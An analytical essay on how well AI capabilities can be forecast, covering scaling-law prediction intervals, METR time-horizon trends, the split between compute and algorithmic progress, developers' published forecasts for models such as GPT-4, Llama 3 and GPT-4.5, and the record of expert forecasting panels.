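The prediction intervals were tested on models such as Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3 70B, after the method was fitted to data that included smaller members of the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score. They were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories. Scores on these two don't rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from differences in score among models that the method rates as equally skilled, so collecting data on more models would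 not narrow the intervals much.

The forecast depends heavily on scores from smaller models in the same family. For the first model in a new family, the forecaster has no such scores for estimating the starting level and must rely on the spread across all families, so the interval should be much wider. Cai and colleagues also assume that every family gains equally from additional parameters and tokens, although this gain is what a developer deciding whether to buy compute cares about most. They name this assumption as something to relax in later work.

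The results of Cai and colleagues also complicate the idea that a given amount of compute produces a given level of general capability. Mathematics depended more on the amount of training text, while common sense depended more on model size. For about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. These optima lie at the edges of the range the researchers allowed and should not be taken literally, but they suggest that the same compute can produce quite different models.

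### The best scores for a given amount of compute

A developer with a strong team may care less about the typical model than about the best that others have achieved with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this upper range in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each of six benchmarks, they fit an S-curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall on or below. They chose 98% instead of the maximum because a few outliers would otherwise determine the curve. Their data include about 5,000 models with existing scores and more than 2,000 that they tested, with releases up to March 2026.

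| Benchmark | Near-best score at 10^24 FLOP | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some early drift |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |

To test whether the curve was stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and measured what share of the next period's models beat it. If nothing had changed, 2% should have beaten it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share stayed within about 2 percentage points of that figure.

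This is encouraging, but developers face a harder test. The last three periods each covered three months, while a data centre takes a year or more to build. Zhang and colleagues also compared only models within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the curve holds over time, not whether it extends to larger budgets. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. In a longer check, the curves from the earlier models still marked the upper limit for most newly tested models, with mathematics again the main exception.

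For models with 13 billion parameters, the near-best score on MATH Level 5 rose from an estimated 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. The rise on MMLU-Pro was smaller, from 15% to 52%. Some of this gain came from more compute, since developers now train small models on far more text. But a model of that size trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP, for which the table gives 54% on MATH Level 5. Unless the late models trained on much more text than that, a developer relying on the table would have underestimated their MATH scores by about 40 points.

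The gains in mathematics also came mainly from models with a lot of compute, while models with little compute hardly improved. Better methods therefore seem to have made compute more valuable, rather than improving every model by the same amount. If that continues, new chips could be worth more when they arrive than the developer estimated from the curve when ordering them.

### Agent forecasts, one year later

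All of these studies depend on knowing how much compute went into each model. Pimpale and colleagues mostly avoided this requirement in their early-2025 forecasts for AI agents by using release dates. They compared six methods on past models, including some that predicted scores directly from compute or release date and some that used an intermediate measure. For their main forecasts, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of models, and then used the rating to predict agent performance.

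One forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, was that the best agents would score 87% and agents with simple tooling 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The benchmark's maintainers measured about 74% for the same model with a minimal agent. The forecast was about 6 points too high for the best agents and 20 points too low for the simple ones.

I think the second error is more interesting, including for investors. Pimpale and colleagues expected good tooling to add 33 points, but it added about 7.

 

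One explanation is that developers had begun training models to work as agents, so the models could do what the tooling used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative.

Flaws in the benchmark make the high forecast hard to judge. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%), had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up.

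A high score is also weak evidence that the work is usable. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and real software work, cites a March 2026 note titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The note found that the software's maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

### Two trends by calendar date

Models eventually solve nearly all the problems in any single benchmark, so forecasters also follow measures that cover a wider range of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch's September 2026 estimate is about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the trend has been steady. But a point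 on the index does not correspond to any particular amount of work, and a developer would still have to find out how much customers would pay for a 14-point gain.

Time horizons are easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software and research tasks, mainly at a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

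The measured rate of growth depends on the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Largely as a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The measurements are particularly weak for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

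METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction reduced the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. *METR Benchmarking* also reports that, in METR's current fit, time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* gives the same doubling time, and about 188 days for the whole period since 2019.

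METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Metavert lists several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that have no published time horizon.

### Three years on from Claude Opus 4.5

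METR's January table contains three doubling times, which differ only in the year the fit begins. If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The table starts from 320 minutes and goes forward three years, or 1,095 days.

| Period used for the fit | Doubling time | Time horizon after three years | In working time, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
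| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | About 250 hours | Six weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | About 1,800 hours | Ten months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | About 28,000 hours | Over 13 years |

The highest of the three forecasts is about 110 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same table. A system that can do six weeks of work on its own would be a very different product from one that can do 13 years of it, and a developer might use the two forecasts to justify very different investments.

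Uncertainty about the starting point matters much less. The ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 4.3, and this factor stays the same however far ahead the forecast goes, whereas an error in the doubling time compounds. Even with the start year fixed at 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time (107 to 161 days) gives forecasts from about 600 to 6,400 hours.

The March correction does not resolve this. Lowering the starting point by 17%, as the correction did for Claude Opus 4.6, would lower all three forecasts by 17% and delay each by less than two months. With the corrected doubling times of 188 and 129 days, the forecasts starting from 320 minutes are about 300 and 1,900 hours, close to the original ones.

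New data have so far favoured faster growth. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, the slowest trend in the table would have reached about 7 hours and the fastest about 9, but the corrected measurement was 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that forecasts she had made on 14 January for the whole year already felt much too conservative a month later. But 12 hours (720 minutes) is still just inside METR's interval for the older model, so one new result cannot settle which trend is right.

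*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a large share of compute spending. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The argument extends Ord's point that early gains from RL took little compute. On this view, the trend fitted to data since 2024 mostly reflects a temporary boost.

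### Separating compute from better methods

Spending, compute and methods all grew together, so even a developer that knew which of these trends would continue could not tell how much of the growth would come from the compute it was about to buy.

The problem is easy to see in a formula. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, and suppose that it depends on compute and on methods that improve steadily with time t:

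y = b × log C + r × t + constant

If compute has also grown exponentially, then log C = g × t plus a constant, and

y = (b × g + r) × t + constant

The trend in model performance over time gives only the total rate of improvement, b × g + r, where b is the effect of compute, g is the growth rate of compute, and r is the rate of improvement from everything else. The trend can't determine b, because any value of b fits equally well if r makes up the difference.

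Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year and time horizons have doubled every 129 days, which is about sevenfold a year. If compute caused three-quarters of that growth (on a logarithmic scale), ten times the compute with the same methods would make the time horizon about eight times longer. If compute caused only a quarter, ten times the compute would double it. Both accounts fit the past trend, but they could lead to opposite decisions about whether to build a data centre.

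Researchers have tried to estimate the contribution of better methods separately, as a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly three times a year. Later estimates are higher and even less certain. One is about six times a year, with a range of 1 to 50, and another is 16 to 60 times. Over a two-year lead time, a gain of three times a year would make existing compute equivalent to 9 times as much, while a gain of 60 times a year would make it equivalent to 3,600 times as much.

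These estimates differ partly because efficiency depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a better method may save little compute at a given loss but a great deal at a given score on a mathematics test. Model size also matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

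Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in small models to huge in large ones, so a developer with little compute would have gained much less from the switch. Compute and methods each made the other more valuable, so there may be no single correct way to divide past progress between them.

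Better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker account for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve that of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they find that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

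That result assumes that AI systems cannot improve their own methods fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute, which many people in the field would dispute. If they can, a slowdown in compute would matter less. The model also describes the whole industry. A single developer may lose less by buying compute late, because it can copy methods that its rivals discovered with their own compute.

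Comparing models released at about the same time with different amounts of compute would help, since their developers had access to similar methods. Even then, the developers that spend the most may also have the best researchers and data, so the comparison could overstate the effect of compute. Outsiders can't make this comparison among the strongest models, because the leading developers of closed models have not published the training compute of their 2026 models. Observational studies therefore rely mainly on open models, and only the developers can check whether the same curves hold for the largest training runs.

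## What developers predicted and what happened

Developers can test a scaling curve on their own largest training runs, and they occasionally publish a forecast for a flagship model together with the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives OpenAI's conditional forecast and the result for GPT-4, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

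### GPT-4 and Llama 3

| | GPT-4, loss | GPT-4, programming | Llama 3, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantity | Loss on OpenAI's own code | Average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | Accuracy on ARC Challenge |
| Compute of the largest model in the fit, relative to the target | At most 1/10,000 | At most 1/1,000 | About 1/3,800 in the first step, 1/50 in the second |
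| Time of the forecast | Shortly after training began | Before training ended, using only information from before it began | Meta says the method works before training begins, but gives no date |
| Result, in the developer's judgement | Highly accurate | Very accurate on one group, almost as good on four, too optimistic on the easiest | Slightly too low |

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss to small models trained in the same way. It measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast extended to 10,000 times the compute of the largest small model, while Gadre and colleagues' longest test of a loss forecast covered a factor of about 300.

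In the earlier example with five pilot runs, a forecast this far out had a standard error of 40% of the excess loss, because the developer also had to estimate the irreducible loss. OpenAI seems to have done much better, perhaps because it ran more pilots, because its pilots were less noisy, or because it was lucky. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI showed the pilots only as points on a graph, gave no figure for the error and did not disclose GPT-4's training compute.

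For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so it used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large sample of attempts. Its formula had the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues later used for whole benchmarks, but it predicted the average of the log pass rates on individual problems.

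An average of logarithms doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score customers see. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time has an average pass rate of 45.5%. A model that solves both 9.5% of the time has almost the same average log pass rate, though its average pass rate is only 9.5%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full HumanEval, but OpenAI published no forecast of that score, or of performance on the 15 hardest problems, where a larger model was most likely to do something its predecessors could not.

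OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Meta's forecast used two steps, as the ladder studies did. Meta trained pilot models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and related their compute to their loss on the right answers in ARC Challenge, then used an S-curve to relate that loss to accuracy. Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, although the flagship's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 3.6 orders of magnitude more than the largest pilot used.

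The second step was a much shorter extrapolation. Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the S-curve, and the flagship used almost 50 times the compute of the largest of them. A developer without earlier large models would have had to guess the upper part of the curve. Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on different data with a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), so the good result is mild evidence that the link between this loss and accuracy can hold despite such changes.

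By 2024, though, strong models scored so close to the maximum on ARC Challenge that a sensible forecast could hardly be far off. After further training, the flagship scored 96.9% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 94.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 96.7%. The two Llama models scored only 51.1% and 46.7% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, so a forecast there would have better shown whether Meta could predict the value of more compute.

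Meta also used its pilots to choose the size of the model. Based on them, it recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. Meta's published formula, tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute, does not reproduce this recommendation. It gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 would account for the whole difference. Meta found that loss changes little around the best size at large budgets, so choosing the wrong size might not have raised the loss much. But Meta trained only one model at this budget, so it never tested the choice.

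### The argument over GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that the company projects a new model's performance from all its previous models. He called GPT-4.5 "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude" and said OpenAI was getting the same returns as before.

In a recorded conversation about the training run, members of the team said that they could predict test loss and that lower loss brought greater intelligence in ways that were hard to specify, such as common sense and a grasp of nuance. OpenAI could check the loss prediction exactly, but the claim about intelligence didn't specify what a customer would be able to do with the model. OpenAI did not publish the predicted or actual loss, although it had written in 2023 that it planned to register predictions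 of various capabilities before training large models.

Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that many early users found it worse than existing reasoning models at mathematics, coding and logic. It solved 38% of problems on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's comparison, o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 61%.

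A model can perform as the scaling trend predicts and still disappoint. Epoch AI finds that, above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 41.4% in Meta's comparison, so ten times the compute should have raised the score to about 53%. GPT-4o, a smaller model, was already scoring 53.6% in mid-2024. If OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold and the trend had held, the new model would only have matched a cheaper one that the company already sold. GPT-4.5 did beat GPT-4o on a number of tests, but OpenAI had improved its methods as well as adding compute.

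The case that GPT-4.5 was on trend comes partly from a blogger, tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The post fits a line to the benchmark scores and training compute of Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, then extends it to ten times the compute of GPT-4. Meta released these models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line.

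A second version of the calculation started from GPT-4's own scores. It added the gain expected from ten times the compute and from two years of better methods, with efficiency growing fourfold a year. Together these are equivalent to 160 times GPT-4's compute. The results were very similar, according to tmychow.

Both versions depend on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, and the first also assumes that OpenAI and Meta convert compute into scores equally well. Neither version isolates the effect of pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as a step forward in scaling both pretraining and post-training, so some of the gain that tmychow credits to the pretraining curve may have come from post-training, which includes RL.

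The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports OpenAI's view that GPT-4.5's improvement on benchmarks was similar to the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users' preferences partly support this view. In 2023, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. According to Chen, they preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and it may understate the gain since GPT-4 because GPT-4o was already better than GPT-4.

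Sceptics point instead to how OpenAI treated GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended it to be GPT-5 but that it never improved enough across the board. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Within about six weeks of the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers. Sceptics also ask why OpenAI did not turn the model into a reasoning model if it was as good as predicted.

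Defenders answer that RL on smaller models was producing larger gains for less money. If so, OpenAI would have had good reason to move on even with pretraining working exactly as expected. Its decision to withdraw the model is evidence about costs and alternatives, but only weak evidence about the scaling curve.

The two sides may be talking about different quantities. Loss can keep falling along the scaling curve while customers notice less and less improvement, for instance if most of the remaining gains are on text that has little to do with their work. OpenAI may well have predicted the loss accurately, but it also needed to predict rivals' models, its own smaller models and the price customers would pay.

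### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

According to Epoch AI, most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost.

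The new methods also let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million without spending more on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

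OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have needed more experiments, more training problems and more time than the company had, because rivals were threatening its revenue. Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to follow the old pattern. You estimates that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

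These are outsiders' estimates, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If they are right, OpenAI changed the scaling curve it relied on for its flagship model within half a year, less time than it takes to build a data centre. OpenAI had partly anticipated the change. Chen said at the launch of GPT-4.5 that the company could now scale reasoning as well as pretraining, and that GPT-5 might combine them.

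A planner who had bought chips based on the pretraining curve would still have found a use for them, because RL, inference and experiments run on much the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. A forecast of that run's size would have been a poor guide to how much compute the company wanted.

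A forecast based only on GPT-5's release date would have been roughly right. Measured by time horizon, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25, while GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36, and Epoch AI considers both gains consistent with the longer trend. A forecaster who knew only that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 might have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

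Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and the gains Ord described, which required little extra compute, would end. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders cannot check the prediction without knowing how much compute went into it.

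### Forecasts with dates

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". His milestones were models at the level of a smart high-school student, then a college student, then someone starting to do PhD-level and professional work. He said he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

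An allowance of a year or two is generous in this field. Time horizons are growing about sevenfold a year, so a two-year error means they are off by a factor of about 50. The milestones also have no agreed test, so two people could disagree by a year about when a model passed one. Amodei's remark is good evidence that the general direction did not surprise him, but it would be hard to decide how many chips to order from a forecast this loose.

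He made a more specific forecast about code in March 2025, when he said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025.

When he told Patel how the forecast had turned out, he said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, which would move the deadline to between August and December. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but the original forecast was not limited to certain places. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share could have been 90%, and a share of merged code may differ from a share of lines written, but Anthropic would probably have said so if the figure were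 well above 90%.

Amodei called the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He described progressively harder ones, which were writing all the code, doing 90% of an engineer's present tasks, doing all of them, and a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. Patel had objected that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already write all of those instructions without replacing programmers. Even a correct forecast of lines written would therefore be weak evidence for predicting revenue. Amodei expected models to handle software tasks from end to end within one or two years of the interview. That claim is more useful, but nobody can settle it yet.

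In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail completely at these goals. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

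OpenAI set a goal eleven months ahead and announced success in the month it had named, which is a better record than most forecasters have. But a goal is a weaker test than a forecast, because the company can direct people and compute towards it and can decide what counts as an intern. Someone who expected an intern to work for days without help would be less sure that OpenAI had succeeded.

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Executives who are spending heavily on AI have little reason to volunteer this, so the remark deserves some weight. But an executive's recollection is poor evidence of what he had expected and by when, so it is hard to tell how large the miss was. He and Amodei were judging much the same industry five months apart, and they had no shared measure, so both could have been right.

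### OpenAI's cyber risk levels

OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, rated that model low. A year later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high, as a precaution. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out the critical level for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it assigned that level. The flagship's rating had risen from low to critical in eighteen months, although OpenAI may not have applied the levels consistently.

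The August statement came 25 days before the rating and was about a model that OpenAI was already using internally. "Cannot rule out" is also compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%. If OpenAI had decided in September that Astra was only at the high level, the August statement would still have been true. The statement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can forecast dangerous capabilities.

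It was more useful as a precaution. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, which a company can reasonably do before it has a precise estimate. A forecast made from small models before training would have given OpenAI time to prepare those controls. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for wanting to predict capabilities.

### How much warning the forecasts gave

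A forecast is useful to an investor only if it arrives before the decision to invest. The table compares when each forecast became available with when the developer could judge the result. The first two rows use leaked figures, reported by Transformer, which suggest that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. The third row is calculated from the compute and chip speeds that Meta published.

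| Forecast | Warning before the result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | About three months |
| GPT-4, programming | At most about three months |
| Llama 3, science questions | At least 67 days, if Meta made it before training |
| AI-written code | Three to six months |
| Automated research intern | About eleven months |
| Critical cyber level | 25 days |

All of these forecasts were made less than a year ahead, and a data centre takes a year or more to build. The forecasts for GPT-4 came after OpenAI had obtained the chips, so the company could use them to anticipate the model's performance but not to decide whether to buy the computing power.

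The pilots used too little compute to be the reason OpenAI waited to make its forecast. A pilot with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have run in about 14 minutes on the full set of chips, or in about a day on 1% of them. But a forecast from small models applies to one method and one dataset, and developers keep changing both until shortly before the final run. A forecast made a year earlier would have been for a model that OpenAI was not going to train.

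Developers use forecasts from scaling curves mainly to set up and monitor large training runs. OpenAI explained that a run as large as GPT-4 is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so it needed methods that behave predictably at every scale. If the loss departs from the predicted curve, something may be wrong with the run. Meta chose the data mixture for its large model by training small models on several mixtures. These uses save a great deal of compute and require only that the curve hold for a few months under fixed conditions.

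When the pilot models lack a capability entirely, a developer learns most about it by testing the large model itself. Testing versions saved during training gives some warning before the run ends, but by then the developer has bought the chips and used much of the compute.

### Who chooses and grades the forecasts

Outsiders see only the forecasts that developers decide to publish. Suppose half of developers' forecasts are right, and developers publish nine in ten of the right ones but only one in ten of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the published forecasts will be right. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions.

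Selective reporting is a bigger concern for task scores than for loss. Meta opens its paper with results on 16 tests but shows its forecast for only one of them. OpenAI plotted one of six groups of programming problems and described the other five in a sentence. Both companies had many results to choose from and may have shown the most flattering ones. Flagship training runs are rare, so OpenAI can't have hidden dozens of failed loss forecasts for models like GPT-4. It would also be difficult to predict by chance the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute as the pilots. The GPT-4 loss forecast is therefore the strongest evidence in the record, even though OpenAI graded it itself.

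Developers have also disclosed some failed predictions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest programming problems, and Meta reported that it had underestimated Llama 3's performance.

Loose wording also makes a prediction easier to count as correct. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI chose the name GPT-4.5 because the model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". By OpenAI's convention, a whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so a tenfold increase adds half a number regardless of how the model performs. If the name reflects compute, it is not evidence about performance. If it instead reflects performance, and the former employees are right that OpenAI had wanted to call the model GPT-5, then the company lowered its target after seeing the result.

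OpenAI's 2023 plan to register its predictions before training would remove much of this doubt if the company filed them with someone outside it. Each prediction would need a number, a margin of error, and a stated test and training budget. The developer could keep the figures secret from rivals until it released the model, but would then have to publish the failed predictions along with the successful ones.

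## Forecasts by expert panels and forecasting groups

The organiser of a forecasting panel writes questions with dated, checkable answers, records everyone's forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and publishes the record however it turns out. Unlike developers, panelists neither choose which of their forecasts to publish nor grade the results themselves. Few panelists can see developers' unpublished results, so a panel is a more independent but less informed check on developers' confidence.

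The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

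For a quantity such as a test score, each panelist gives a median, the value that the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and often a range around it. The organiser then reports the middle answer as the view of the "median expert". That single number doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

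The panel's caution is useful only if its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, which found that collective forecasts are generally calibrated but show systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. On AI benchmarks, early forecasts were mostly too low.

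### Scores that rose faster than expected

In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached about 50% that month.

A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields, produced the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what later happened.

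| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes aren't independent, since one unexpected advance in language models could raise all of them. But the forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did. Across all 38 resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, even the group's median forecast did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

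LEAP's first results on AI benchmarks look similar. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

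The evidence is weaker than a five-year error suggests. GPT-5.2 got its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's problems change over time. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, and if developers test many models, the chance that at least one scores this high by luck is greater. Still, under the question's rules, the final answer can't be below 33%.

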